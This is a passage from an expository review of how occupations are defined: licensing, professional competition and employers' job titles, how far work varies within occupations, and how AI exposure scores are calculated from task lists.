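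Other countries have similar rates on average. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) combines existing surveys with new ones in countries such as Argentina, India, Mexico and South Africa. In the typical country among the 44 studied, about 25 percent of workers have a license. Denmark has the lowest rate, at 14 percent, and India's is among the highest, at 42.5 percent. The surveys focus on the formal sector, so the Indian figure probably overstates the share among all Indian workers, many of whom work informally. The estimates also depend on people reporting their own credentials correctly.

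Most workers are in occupations that no license defines. The critics' claim that occupational labels follow licensing law is mostly wrong for office staff, programmers and factory workers, so something else must keep their labels stable. The claim is much stronger for lawyers, nurses and teachers.

Where a license exists, it affects who joins the occupation. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, matched state licensing rules to survey data on workers from 2015 to 2022. The paper estimates that licensing lowers a worker's probability of entering an occupation by 2.2 percentage points, or 24 percent, and finds no significant effect on leaving. Fees and minimum requirements for age and education account for most of the effect on entry. Licensing thus makes an occupation's membership more stable than its tasks alone would, and easier to follow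 in the data over time.

### Why states licensed some occupations and not others

Licensing on this scale is fairly recent. In the early United States, private medical societies "licensed" physicians, but practicing without a license was legal. The main penalty was that unlicensed physicians couldn't sue patients for unpaid fees. Modern licensing laws appeared in the late 19th century and covered about 6 percent of workers by 1950. Carollo and colleagues estimate that if no new laws had been passed after 1950, the share would have reached only 12 percent by 2020, roughly half the actual figure.

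To find out what drove the growth, they recorded when each of 48 states began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. They then scored the occupations on three features that might justify regulation to protect the public. The first, criticality, combines the consequences of an error with how often and how freely the worker makes decisions. The other two are the complexity of the tasks and the amount of direct contact with people.

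State regulation itself might lead workers to rate their own job as riskier, so the researchers predicted the scores from task descriptions in O*NET and in the 1939 and 1977 editions of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*.

States were more likely to regulate occupations that posed more risk to consumers. In 2020, an occupation one standard deviation above average in criticality was 7 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state. The difference was also 7 points for complexity, and 9 points for contact with people. States also tended to regulate the riskiest occupations first, starting with physicians, pharmacists and attorneys.

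But the three scores, together with general differences between states, account for only about a fifth of the variation in which occupations each state regulates. Every state licenses barbers and cosmetologists, whose work is below average in both criticality and complexity. In the first half of the 20th century, states extended regulation to steadily less risky and less complex work.

Before 1940, states regulated an occupation sooner if it had more practitioners there, which fits the idea that a licensing board has fixed costs and needs enough fee-paying members to cover them. This relationship was much weaker after 1940, although poorer employment data may explain part of the decline. Imitation of neighboring states was important both before and after 1940. Up to 1940, a state was more than twice as likely to regulate an occupation in a given year if all of its neighbors had already done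 so.

Practitioners also organized to get licenses. The researchers collected founding dates for state associations in nine occupations, including nurses, accountants and lawyers, and compared states before and after an association appeared. Within five years of an association's founding, the occupation was about 20 percentage points more likely to be regulated than in states without one. Founding a national association had no such effect. Civil engineers were an exception to the state-level pattern, probably because the American Society of Civil Engineers at first opposed licensing and helped defeat bills in several states.

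The 20-point estimate is persuasive evidence that associations and licensing went together, but weaker evidence that associations caused licensing. Regulation was not already rising in states that were about to gain an association, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation. But practitioners who already wanted a license may have founded an association to get one. This happened with Maryland's nurses, who wrote in 1906, three years after organizing, that state registration had been the main early work of all the nursing associations.

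Competition gave practitioners a reason to want licensing laws. Between 1870 and 1940, states were more likely to regulate an occupation when more immigrants were entering it, and many of the early statutes required American citizenship. Such a requirement changes who may do the work but not the tasks involved.

Most licensed occupations existed long before they were licensed. Carollo and colleagues checked when each occupation first appeared in the Census Bureau's index of occupations, and found that most regulation came after the occupation was established enough to be listed. Legislators usually drew a legal boundary around a group that employers, customers and statisticians already recognized.

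The boundary is hard to remove once it is in place. States later replaced more than half of certification and registration laws with full licensing, and permanently repealed fewer than 5 percent of the regulations in the study. Many of the repeals came when hardly anyone was left to regulate, as with the licenses for horseshoers and watchmakers.

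## How do custom and employers' choices shape job titles and occupations?

Most occupations developed without a licensing law. Competition between groups of experts explains some of their boundaries, and employers' habits explain many of the others.

### Competition for problems

The best-known account of how experts divide up work is the sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988). Abbott starts from the problems people want solved, such as an illness, a tax bill or a quarrel over a will. A profession has jurisdiction over a problem when others accept its claim to be the group that deals with it. Usually more than one group could deal with the problem, and the boundary between two professions reflects the outcome of their last contest. On this view, understanding what accountants do also requires knowing which kinds of work lawyers have won and lost.

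Professions that compete for the same work sometimes end up sharing it. A 2019 review of the book, also called *The system of professions*, mentions that lawyers and accountants did so, while psychotherapists took over work from the clergy.

Abbott thought that abstract knowledge gave professions their advantage. Any occupation can defend its existing work, but a group with a general theory can describe a new problem as a case of something it already treats. *The professions as an object of study* (2008), an essay on his work, quotes his list of problems that medicine had recently taken over, including alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children.

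His case study of "personal problems" covers everyday troubles such as anxiety, grief and exhaustion. Between 1850 and 1875, no profession in the United States specialized in them, and people took them to a minister or a family doctor. Neurologists then made the first strong claim to treat them, by grouping the complaints as "nervousness", attributing them to exhaustion of the nervous system and prescribing rest or electrical treatment.

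Psychiatrists came next. They had mostly run asylums, but early in the 20th century they argued that ordinary difficulties in coping with life could grow into mental illness, which brought those difficulties within psychiatry. Psychotherapy gave them a way to treat these problems. Some Boston clergymen offered their own mixture of religious and medical counseling, but many physicians attacked it and it soon faded. By the 1920s theology students were training in mental hospitals and learning to see parishioners' troubles as psychiatrists did, a change Abbott called "The Clergy Surrender".

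People's troubles stayed much the same, but both the job title of the person who handled them and the work itself changed. A minister who prays with a widow and a therapist who asks about her childhood perform different tasks, so researchers can still learn something about tasks from an occupational boundary that came out of a dispute between professions over who should do the work.

Work can also leave a profession, as cataloguing did with librarians. Librarians faced competition from microfilm and then computers, and took on new work in schools. Meanwhile, they turned cataloguing from a specialist skill into a set of written rules, and lower-ranking clerical staff took it over. A study that tracked only the number of librarians would miss that change.

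Abbott's theory explains the past better than it predicts the future. The 2019 review concludes that it can show where contests are likely but not who will win them. The theory is also less useful for explaining the work of warehouse staff or receptionists, who have no body of abstract theory with which to claim new problems. Their employers usually name and define their jobs.

### Why employers create so many titles

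Burton, Cohen and Lounsbury (2016) point out that a job may or may not fit an occupation that outsiders recognize. An employer can split a job, merge two or rename one without consulting anyone. The SOC committee often sees the results. In replies published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it refused a separate code for web administrators because employers use that title in different ways. It also refused separate codes for treasurers and controllers because those titles usually don't indicate distinct work.

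In *The Proliferation of Job Titles in Organizations*, Baron and Bielby (1986) examined whether some organizations have many more job titles than others because they have more kinds of work. They used records on several hundred California workplaces, which government job analysts had collected for the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Larger and more bureaucratic organizations had more titles, as one would expect, since a large organization can employ more specialists. But organizations that employed both men and women also had more titles.

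*Men and Women at Work* (1986) looked at occupations that included both sexes in nearly 300 workplaces. When an employer had men and women in the same occupation, it typically gave them different titles. Some of those titles may reflect real differences in duties, because the occupations were defined in detail but were not perfectly uniform. But duties are unlikely to have divided so neatly by sex unless employers divided them that way.

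In *Categorical Imperatives*, Strang and Baron (1990) studied job titles in California's state agencies. A single civil service system covered these agencies, so their lines of work are easier to compare than those of unrelated firms. Strang and Baron found more distinct titles in lines of work with a balance of men and women than in those dominated by either sex. Baron and his colleagues argue that organizations use these distinctions to reduce conflict and dissatisfaction in mixed workplaces. Differences in the work therefore explain only part of the number of titles.

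Custom within an industry also affects job titles. In *Structure at Work*, Haveman, Swaminathan and Johnson (2016) found that shared expectations about generalist and specialist wineries limited how many jobs and functions the wineries' titles distinguished. The limits were weaker where outside rules required an organization to separate certain categories of work. Two wineries could therefore divide the same tasks among different numbers of titles because people see one as a generalist and the other as a specialist.

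A researcher who counts titles to measure how varied work is will therefore overestimate variety in some organizations and underestimate it in others. Official occupations remove much of this error by grouping many titles under one code, but someone has to choose the code, and workers may object to the choice.

### Are emergency dispatchers clerical workers?

The largest such objection concerns the people who answer 911 calls and send police, firefighters or ambulances. The SOC places them in office and administrative support, alongside receptionists and bill collectors. During the last revision, the committee received 4,466 requests to rename these workers "public safety telecommunicators" and move them to protective service, alongside police officers and firefighters. Torres (2024), the first former dispatcher to serve in Congress, makes the same case in *Occupational Reclassification for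 Public Safety Telecommunicators*.

Both sides agree on most of what dispatchers do. They take calls, enter information into a system and, in most jurisdictions, coordinate with the crews. The two sides disagree about what makes one kind of work similar to another. APCO's *Ask Your U.S. Representatives to Co-Sponsor the 9-1-1 SAVES Act*, a campaign page from the dispatchers' professional association, stresses the purpose and consequences of the work. Dispatchers coach callers through first aid during shootings, and some have saved officers from an ambush by recognizing the sound of a shotgun over the phone.

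The committee accepted that dispatchers' work protects the public, but replied that the SOC groups occupations by type of work, not common purpose. It considered speaking, listening and typing closer to office work than to patrolling or putting out fires. Of the hundreds of job descriptions it reviewed, 60 percent also included clerical duties such as filing. It also compared injuries and found that dispatchers mostly suffer strains and falls, while protective workers are more likely to be hurt by another person.

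The committee's ten principles don't mention injuries, and APCO complained that such improvised tests would exclude occupations already in the protective group. At an earlier stage the committee also said that most dispatchers are not allowed to talk callers through medical procedures, which APCO denies. A survey of call centers could settle that dispute, but not whether purpose or physical activity should count for more.

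The committee found some form of "dispatcher" in 93 percent of job postings and descriptions and "telecommunicator" in only 4 percent, so it kept "dispatcher" in the title. In November 2017 the Office of Management and Budget adopted "telecommunicator" for the official title anyway, but did not change the occupation's category.

The Congressional Research Service's *Public Safety Telecommunicator Reclassification* (2025) reports that Torres acknowledges a new federal category would not directly change anyone's pay or benefits. Campaigners want recognition and hope that states will follow the federal change. By October 2024, 25 states had already reclassified dispatchers by law or resolution. CBS News' *911 dispatchers classified as first responders under new Pennsylvania law* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania made dispatchers first responders in October 2026. The public employees' union AFSCME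 (2026) says the law also expands their access to services.

The federal government has not yet decided on the move. Fitzpatrick and Torres (2026) exaggerated when they wrote to the Office of Management and Budget in July that nobody opposes it. A commenter in the last revision asked for no change, and some policymakers object that a move would interrupt data series. The office has said that neither the number of comments nor the perceived importance of the workers will affect the committee's advice.

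Moving dispatchers from the major group for office staff to the one for police, guards and firefighters would not change their tasks or any exposure score based on those tasks. But unemployment records give only the major group, so a dispatcher's score based on those records would change from the old group's average to the new group's.

Education researchers have also asked for a separate code. The committee turned down 537 such requests, saying that it classifies researchers by the work they do and not by subject. Yet the SOC has separate codes for economists, sociologists, political scientists and historians, who differ largely by subject. Those disciplines have had familiar names for longer, which may be why they have codes and education research does not. AERA, the education researchers' association, applied again for the 2028 revision.

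### New titles, and an old one that spread

Some titles are too new to have a code. The Census Bureau keeps an index of the titles people report, and economists can date new titles by comparing editions of the index. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller have used this method to study what they call new work. "Mental health aide" entered their list in 1970 and "conference planner" in 1990. A title can be in use for years before it reaches the index, so these dates are late estimates of when the titles came into use.

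The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarizes the group's 2026 paper, which uses people's descriptions of their own occupations in the 1940 and 1950 censuses and in surveys from 2011 to 2023. In the later period, 18 percent of American workers were in jobs introduced since 1970. Much of the new work in 1950 was in factories and offices, but the largest share of it is now professional and managerial.

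The study found that people in new work earn more than similar people in existing work. This suggests that new titles are more than new names, since a new name alone should not affect pay. The premium shrinks as the work gets older, and it is four times as large for new work linked to technology as for other new work, such as jobs that reflect changing tastes. The four economists infer that new work requires expertise that is scarce at first and becomes more common as others learn it.

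Fashion could produce some of the same pattern. Employers may give a new title to their best-paid staff first and to everyone else later, so the premium would fade without any change in skills. It is less clear why fashion would favor technology so strongly. The study's evidence from the Second World War also suggests that new titles came with new production and so reflected changes in the work. In 1950, the share of employment in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties where the government had paid for large war plants than in similar counties. There was no such difference in 1940.

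Old titles can also move to new work. "Engineer" had spread well beyond bridges and machines before anyone wrote software. In the SOC, locomotive engineers drive trains and sales engineers belong to the sales group. In 1968 the organizers of a NATO conference chose the phrase "software engineering" to provoke programmers by implying that their work needed the theory and discipline of established branches of engineering. Companies adopted the title for people who write code, whether or not their work had gained that theory and discipline.

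Official lists adopted the title "engineer" for some software jobs, then dropped it. The 2000 SOC had codes for "computer software engineers", which the 2010 version renamed "software developers". In the next revision, the committee refused to call software testers engineers because users might confuse the job with the engineering occupations. An analyst who searches job advertisements for "engineer" will therefore find a very different set of jobs from one who uses the SOC's engineering codes. The two sets may differ less where the law restricts who can use the title.

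### When custom follows the work

Many conventional labels do separate different kinds of work. One commenter asked the committee to merge shampooers with hairdressers, who also wash hair. The committee refused because hairdressers do a wider range of tasks and need training or certification. It then changed shampooing from a required duty of hairdressers to an optional one, so that the definitions matched the distinction salons already made.

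The line between childcare workers and preschool teachers is harder to draw. In the last revision, 297 submissions asked the committee to add teaching to the definition of childcare workers and move them to the education group, while 37 asked it to leave them where they were. The committee agreed that the duties overlap but kept the two occupations separate because childcare workers mainly feed, dress and supervise children, while preschool teachers follow a curriculum or lesson plans.

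Status was probably part of that dispute, as it was for dispatchers, but the committee could point to a difference in tasks. A job that combines two occupations is classified under the more skilled one, so a childcare worker who also teaches counts as a teacher, whatever her employer calls her.

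## Do people in the same occupation do the same work?

The SOC committee could separate childcare workers from preschool teachers because their duties differ. Exposure scores also rest on the assumption that preschool teachers do much the same work as each other, since everyone in an occupation gets the same score. Researchers have tested this assumption with workers' own accounts, employers' answers and job advertisements. They find substantial differences within many occupations, although some of the measured variation is error.

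### Variation between and within occupations

Suppose every worker has an individual exposure score between 0 and 1. The variance of these scores is their average squared distance from the overall mean, and it splits exactly into two parts. One is the variance between the averages of different occupations, and the other is the average variance within occupations:

V = Σ p<sub>o</sub>(m<sub>o</sub> − m)² + Σ p<sub>o</sub>v<sub>o</sub>

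Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of workers in occupation o, m<sub>o</sub> is their average score, v<sub>o</sub> is the variance of their scores, and m is the average score for all workers.

The first term's share of V measures how well a set of labels predicts exposure. If everyone in each occupation had the same score, the second term would be zero, the share would be 100 percent, and a researcher could work out anyone's exposure from the label. If the labels were random, the share would be close to zero.

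In a hypothetical workforce, half the people are lawyers and half are paralegals. Half of the lawyers work in court and score 0.2, and the other half draft documents and score 0.6. Half of the paralegals score 0.4 and half score 0.8. The two occupations average 0.4 and 0.6, so the variance between occupations is 0.01, the variance within them is 0.04, and the labels account for 20 percent of the total. A researcher who gives everyone their occupation's average will typically be wrong by 0.20. Giving everyone the overall average instead raises the typical error only to 0.22. The occupation averages are still exactly right, so the same labels would work well for comparing lawyers and paralegals as groups.

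The share also depends on who is in the sample. If we added roofers, who have very low exposure, the variance between occupations would rise and occupation labels would look more informative, even though lawyers would differ from one another as much as before. Random errors in scoring individual jobs usually have the opposite effect, because they add to the variance within occupations and make the labels look less informative than they are.

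### Workers' descriptions of their jobs

In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel (2013) used a survey that asked workers about their own tasks, and found that tasks varied meaningfully among workers in the same occupation. The sample was small, with 1,333 workers in a typical analysis.

Labussière and Bol (2026), in *Are Occupations “Bundles of Skills”?*, tested whether differences in tasks within an occupation were more than noise by checking whether they helped to predict pay. Using workers' own tasks, rather than only the average tasks of their occupation, raised the share of wage variation explained from 27 percent to 34 percent at best. Random errors in the workers' answers could not have produced that increase. However, the differences in tasks may not have caused the differences in pay, since employers may give harder tasks to people they already pay more.

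A larger body of evidence comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Interviewers wrote down what people said about their work, but for decades researchers saw only the occupation codes assigned from those answers. Martin-Caughey (2021), in *What's in an Occupation?*, analyzed the original words from 1972 to 2018. She scored every pair of people within an occupation on how similar their words were, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. She then averaged these scores for each occupation, separately for job titles and task descriptions.

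Some occupations were much more uniform than others. Those with higher prestige, education and income had more uniform job titles but slightly less uniform tasks. Lawyers would fit this pattern, since most call themselves lawyers or attorneys whether they defend burglars or draft leases. A researcher who judged an occupation's uniformity by its job titles would therefore overestimate how similar the work is in some of the professions that AI researchers study most.

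Titles and tasks varied more within occupations that had a more even mix of men and women. Baron and his colleagues had already found that employers give men and women different titles, sometimes for similar duties. Martin-Caughey's results suggest that the duties often differ too. She told Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center (2024) that titles and tasks can also reveal a worker's authority and seniority. If men and women in one occupation hold different titles, she argues, segregation "runs deeper than occupation-based research can tell us".

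Her index compares words, so it only approximately measures how similar the work is. Two truckers might describe the same job as "drive a truck" and "haul freight", which share no words. More educated people may also describe their work at greater length or in more varied language, which could explain why tasks appear slightly less uniform in prestigious occupations.

### Employers' descriptions

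The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers about tasks in its Occupational Requirements Survey, which it runs to help the Social Security Administration decide disability claims. Interviewers select particular jobs at a workplace and ask what the people in them must do. *What Makes Work from Home Work?* (Nestoriak and Oh, 2025) uses the answers collected for about 102,000 jobs from 2018 to 2022 to study which jobs allow telework.

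A language model matched each task an employer mentioned to the most similar statement in O*NET. In a hand check of 230 matches, about 84 percent were reasonable. Only 40 percent of the tasks matched a statement from the job's own occupation, even though the model also took the occupation's title into account. This is partly because O*NET has near-identical statements for related occupations, but a great deal of work still seems to be common to several occupations.

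Occupational labels predict telework more accurately for some occupations than for others. In 229 of the 438 occupations with an estimate, fewer than 0.5 percent of workers may telework, so the label leaves almost no uncertainty. Among lawyers, 67 percent may telework, which is much higher than the share for all workers but still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any particular lawyer.

Tasks explain some of the difference between jobs in the same occupation. Customer service jobs that allow telework are less likely to involve helping other people or communicating within the organization. Software developers who are allowed to telework are less likely to have to train others. These patterns match earlier studies of individual firms, which suggests that employers' answers capture real differences.

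The results were weaker when Nestoriak and Oh compared jobs within every occupation at once. Of four task categories involving coworkers, only assisting others still had a clear relationship with telework. They think there may be too little variation within most occupations to detect relationships for the other three. The published version, *Work from Home* (2026), still concludes that tasks vary meaningfully within occupations, but neither version estimates what share of all task variation occurs within occupations. Employers answer an open question and may forget tasks, so two identical jobs can look different in the data.

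### Skills in job advertisements

Labussière and Bol studied British job advertisements from 2019. The data company Lightcast had extracted the skills each employer asked for, about five per advertisement. In a sample of 600,000 advertisements, they used a statistical model to group skills that tend to appear together into 19 categories, such as financial operations or patient care. Each job's skill profile is its mix of these categories. About half of the jobs drew mainly on one category, and the others combined several.

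They next measured how much the profiles of different occupational groups overlapped. Most narrow groups in the British classification were no more similar to others in the same broad group than to groups outside it, though they should have been if the classification grouped jobs by skill. Construction supervisors, for instance, had a different profile from the roofers and carpenters classified near them, while health professionals and teachers had similar profiles despite belonging to separate groups.

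Labussière and Bol conclude that even detailed occupations are not coherent bundles of skills. Their comparison supports this conclusion better for broad groups than for detailed occupations, because it measures whether groups differ and only indirectly whether the jobs within each group are alike. For example, two occupations could have the same skill profile even if the jobs within each were identical.

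Their wage analysis is more informative about detailed occupations. The 369 occupations at the most detailed level explained 39.6 percent of the variation in advertised wages, and adding the skill profiles raised this to 46.0 percent. Skills therefore explained about a tenth of the variation that occupations did not, close to the fraction in Autor and Handel's much smaller survey. Skills differ enough within occupations to affect pay, but most of the wage variation within occupations has some other source or is noise.

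Two advertisements in the study show why the noise is hard to remove. Both were for a legionella risk assessor, someone who checks water systems for dangerous bacteria, and each listed six skills. One list included water sampling and knowledge of cooling towers, and that job's profile was 89 percent facility maintenance. The other included Word, Excel and site surveys, and its profile was 39 percent facility maintenance, with most of the rest in office administration and project management. Labussière and Bol infer that the first job is mostly on site and the second involves more office work. That is plausible, but two employers could also have written these lists for the same job, one of them taking water sampling for granted.

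Advertisements with the wrong occupation code also make an occupation look more varied than it is, because they bring in another occupation's skills. In a 2013 test of Lightcast's American data, the software chose the right detailed occupation for only 73 percent of advertisements.

### The UK Civil Service

*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, the study of UK Civil Service job descriptions, provides the closest look at variation in AI exposure itself. It covers 283,484 vacancies advertised between 2018 and 2026. A language model extracted 2.7 million tasks from them, and eight models estimated how much of each task current AI could do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study averages the eight scores for each task, then combines the task scores into an average for each advertised job, which it calls a role.

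The workforce's average exposure is 0.363, with a total variance of 0.0221. Differences among tasks within a single role account for 65.3 percent of that variance. Profession and grade together, the closest thing in the data to an occupation, account for only 4.0 percent.

No label for a whole job can account for differences among that job's own tasks. A government lawyer might spend the morning questioning a witness, which AI can do little of, and the afternoon summarizing documents, which it can do largely by itself. Those two tasks would differ just as much if the lawyer had an occupation code that nobody else shared. A fair comparison therefore leaves out differences within a job, so the two figures above don't show that labels miss 96 percent of what they should capture.

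The remaining 34.7 percent of the variance lies between roles. Profession and grade account for 4.0 of those 34.7 points, or about 12 percent. The study's figures for department come from a second calculation, which groups roles by profession, grade and department.

| Source of variation | Share of total variance | Share of variance between roles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks within the same role | 65.3% | – |
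| Profession and grade | 4.0% | 12% |
| Department, in addition | 9.4% | 27% |
| Roles alike in all three | 21.3% | 61% |

Twelve percent is still very low. If we gave every role the average for the whole Civil Service, we would typically be wrong by about 0.09. Using the average for the role's profession and grade would reduce the error only to about 0.08. Knowing where someone works improves the prediction more, but part of that gain is automatic, because the finer groups contain fewer vacancies and each advertisement therefore has more influence on its group's average.

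These percentages probably understate how much occupations would explain in the economy as a whole. The Civil Service is one employer, with few of the manual jobs that create large differences between occupations. Its 31 professions, plus an "Other" category, are also much broader than SOC occupations, and one of them, Operational Delivery, covers 53 percent of the advertised roles. The study therefore shows that coarse labels work badly within a large bureaucracy, but it doesn't measure what share the SOC's 867 detailed occupations would explain among all American workers.

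The study also looks at three familiar occupations and compares their advertised tasks with the standard task lists:

| Occupation | Civil Service roles | Average exposure in those roles | Using O*NET's tasks | Using ISCO's tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Economists | 2,818 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| HR managers | 3,600 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Lawyers | 3,770 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The standard task lists and the Civil Service's own job advertisements give fairly similar estimates of exposure to automation for HR managers and lawyers, but the lists give a much higher estimate for economists. Government economists may do less of the data analysis and report writing on those lists, or their advertisements may leave that work out.

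The tasks O*NET lists for lawyers also vary more in exposure than those in a typical Civil Service role, with a standard deviation of 0.18 compared with 0.11. One likely reason is that the list combines the work of several kinds of lawyer, so it is more varied than the work of any one kind.

### How much of the difference is noise?

Some of the variation between Civil Service roles must come from the scoring, because the models disagreed completely about some tasks. Three models scored "photocopying and scanning documents" 0 because the task is physical, and another scored it 1.0 because existing technology can automate it. Disagreements this large were concentrated in junior clerical jobs.

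Averaging eight models removes much of this error. The study reports a correlation of 0.68 between the scores that two current models from different companies gave to whole roles. If that is typical and the models' errors are independent, the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives

(8 × 0.68) / (1 + 7 × 0.68) ≈ 0.94

If the models' errors were independent, only about 6 percent of the variation between roles would come from the quirks of individual models. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because models are trained on similar text and may make the same mistake about a task.

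Comparisons with people give confidence in the models' average scores, but not in any single judge's. Fifteen reviewers who work on AI tools for the Civil Service scored 71 tasks from ten roles, and their average had a correlation of 0.89 with the models' average. Individual reviewers often disagreed, and ten roles are too few to establish how well the models rank thousands of similar jobs.

The scores depend heavily on when the models were built, so the ranking of roles can change even if the work stays the same. The researchers rescored 10,000 vacancies with older versions of two models, and the correlations between old and new scores for whole roles were only 0.54 and 0.36. The newer models may make fewer mistakes, or their scores may reflect that AI can now do more.

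The wording of advertisements is probably a bigger source of error. Managers write advertisements to attract applicants, sometimes reuse old ones, and tend to leave out routine administration. The order of the tasks also affects the score, because the researchers assumed that tasks listed first take more time. In an advertisement with eight tasks, the first counts for about 28 percent of the role and the last for less than 4 percent. The researchers chose these weights after talking to hiring managers. Other weights gave similar overall results, but two advertisements that list the same duties in a different order would still get different scores.

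The study did not compare separate advertisements for the same job, which would be the best test of this error, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the error's size. Suppose each advertisement lists eight tasks, the median number, chosen at random from a much longer list of everything the job involves. Identical jobs would then get different scores by chance. Given how much tasks vary within a role, chance would add about 0.003 to the variance between roles, more than a third of the measured 0.0077.

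Removing that much noise would raise the share explained by profession and grade from 12 percent to just under 20 percent. Managers don't choose tasks at random, so this kind of error is probably smaller than the calculation assumes. Reused advertisements also have the opposite effect, because they make different jobs look the same. Noise is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 12 percent, but it probably doesn't explain most of the variation among people with the same profession and grade.

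### Group averages and hiring

Labels that predict individual jobs poorly can still produce useful averages, as in the example of lawyers and paralegals. Hiring data in the Civil Service study provide some evidence of this. The study sorted jobs into 949 groups by department, profession and grade, measured each group's average exposure before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and tracked the number of jobs advertised each month until March 2026.

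More exposed groups later advertised fewer jobs than less exposed ones, relative to their own earlier levels. The difference was small and uncertain in the first year. In the second year, a group that typically advertised three jobs a month advertised about 10 percent fewer if its average exposure was one standard deviation (0.048) higher. The relationship remained statistically significant through early 2026 and held when the researchers excluded the largest groups or changed the comparison period.

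They also tested whether hiring held up better in jobs that mix exposed and unexposed tasks, where staff could move to the work AI can't do. The estimates were in that direction but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

The study had no data on which departments used AI, so it can't show that AI caused the decline. Budget cuts or reorganizations that happened to affect exposed jobs could produce the same pattern. The decline was also gradual, with no sharp break in any month. Still, the result shows that group averages can be related to later hiring even when they hide most of the variation among individual roles. The result gives weaker support to national scores based on a standard task list, because these groups were narrower than professions and their scores came from the employer's own advertisements.

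### Are licensed occupations more uniform?

Licensing could make the work within an occupation more uniform, because everyone has to complete similar training and pass similar exams. It could also do the opposite, since a broad license like a lawyer's allows its holders to specialize in very different work. None of these studies directly compares how uniform the work is in licensed and unlicensed occupations, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

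Martin-Caughey found that job titles were more uniform, and tasks slightly less uniform, in occupations with high education and prestige, many of which require a license. This is consistent with licensing standardizing titles more than tasks. But her result doesn't test licensing, because many prestigious occupations require no license and many licensed ones, such as barbering, have little prestige.

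In the British advertisements, health and teaching professionals, many of whom work in regulated professions, had skill profiles that set them apart from most other groups. Skilled construction workers also stood out, however, and jobs within an occupation can vary even when the occupation is distinct from others. Advertisements may also be a poor guide to regulated jobs, because an employer who asks for a registered nurse has no need to list the skills that registration guarantees. Labussière and Bol checked a sample of regulated professions and thought this omission unlikely to change their findings much. They leave the effect of licensing on the content of jobs to future research.

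Researchers could look for that effect in the United States, where many occupations need a license in some states but not in others. They could compare how much tasks vary within the same occupation on each side of a state line.

### The same occupation in another country or decade

Occupations may also be more uniform in some countries than in others. British schools and universities mostly provide general education, and over 80 percent of the job advertisements in Labussière and Bol's data name no preferred qualification. In Germany and the Netherlands, many more jobs require a specific vocational qualification. Labussière and Bol suggest that the weak link between training and jobs in Britain may make work within each occupation more varied, and they expect the United States to be similar. Their data cover only Britain, so the comparison with other countries remains a prediction.

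The average content of an occupation can also differ between countries, since English will-writers may do work that Georgia reserves for lawyers, but there is better evidence on change over time. Economists often separate two ways in which the work of a whole economy can change. If s<sub>o</sub> is the share of workers in occupation o, and t<sub>o</sub> is the average amount of some task they do, the change in the economy's total is

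ΔT = Σ t̄<sub>o</sub>Δs<sub>o</sub> + Σ s̄<sub>o</sub>Δt<sub>o</sub>

where a bar means the average of the starting and ending values. The first sum captures people moving between occupations, and the second captures changes in the work within them. Typing could become rarer because there are fewer secretaries, or because each secretary types less. A researcher with a fixed task list for every occupation can see only the first change.

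*The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017) used the text of job advertisements from 1960 to 2000 to measure changes within occupations and movement between them. Changes within occupations were at least as important in explaining the decline of routine tasks, which agrees with what Autor, Levy and Murnane had found about computers. *Within-Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, 2020) found that changes within occupations outweighed movement between them from 2005 to 2015.

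Jobs do not always change so fast. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked employers whether the pandemic had altered the requirements of their jobs, 77 percent reported no change, 22 percent reported temporary changes and only 1 percent reported permanent ones. But the studies of routine work cover decades, and small changes add up over that time. An old task list may therefore be accurate enough for a comparison over a year or two, but it is a poor basis for comparing the work of people who held the same occupation twenty years apart.

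## How does an occupation get an AI exposure score, and what does the label do to it?

Researchers usually calculate an occupation's AI exposure score in four steps. They take the occupation's task list, most often from O*NET, and score each task for how much AI could help with it. They then decide how much weight each task should have, and average the scores:

E<sub>o</sub> = Σ w<sub>ok</sub> s<sub>ok</sub>

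Here s<sub>ok</sub> is the score of task k in occupation o, between 0 and 1, and w<sub>ok</sub> is the task's weight. The weights in each occupation add up to 1, and each is ideally the share of working time the task takes. With those weights, a score of 0.6 means roughly that 60 percent of the hours in the occupation go to work AI could speed up. The formula has no variable for individual workers.

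### Scoring tasks by time saved

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the most cited scores of this kind. They took 19,265 task descriptions from O*NET and asked whether access to a language model would let someone finish each task in half the time or less, at the same quality. Human annotators and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, each sorted the tasks into four classes:

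| Class | Meaning | Usual score |
|---|---|---:|
| E0 | AI can't halve the time | 0 |
| E1 | A language model alone can halve it | 1 |
| E2 | A model can halve it only with extra software built around it | 0.5 |
| E3 | A model can halve it only if it can also interpret images | 0.5 |

Under the rubric, a task that AI speeds up by 45 percent scores 0, while one that it speeds up by 50 percent can score 1. To combine the task scores, the study gave core tasks up to twice the weight of supplemental ones.

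The half score for E2 strongly affects how many workers count as exposed. By the human annotators' ratings, 3 percent of American workers had over half of their tasks exposed to language models alone. Fully counting tasks that need extra software or other kinds of generative AI raised that to as much as 49 percent. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, which rescored O*NET's tasks with seven newer models, describes the weight on such tasks as a choice that no data can settle. Its main index gives fewer exposed workers than the 2023 study with the half score, but more when only direct exposure counts.

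The line between E1 and E2 also moves as AI improves. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, count a task as directly exposed if a current AI agent can halve the time it takes using an ordinary browser and office software. Much of what these agents can do would have needed special software in 2023, so a task's score can rise from 0.5 to 1 although the work is the same. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the original ratings describe what was technically feasible in early 2023, and that people who reuse them don't always mention this.

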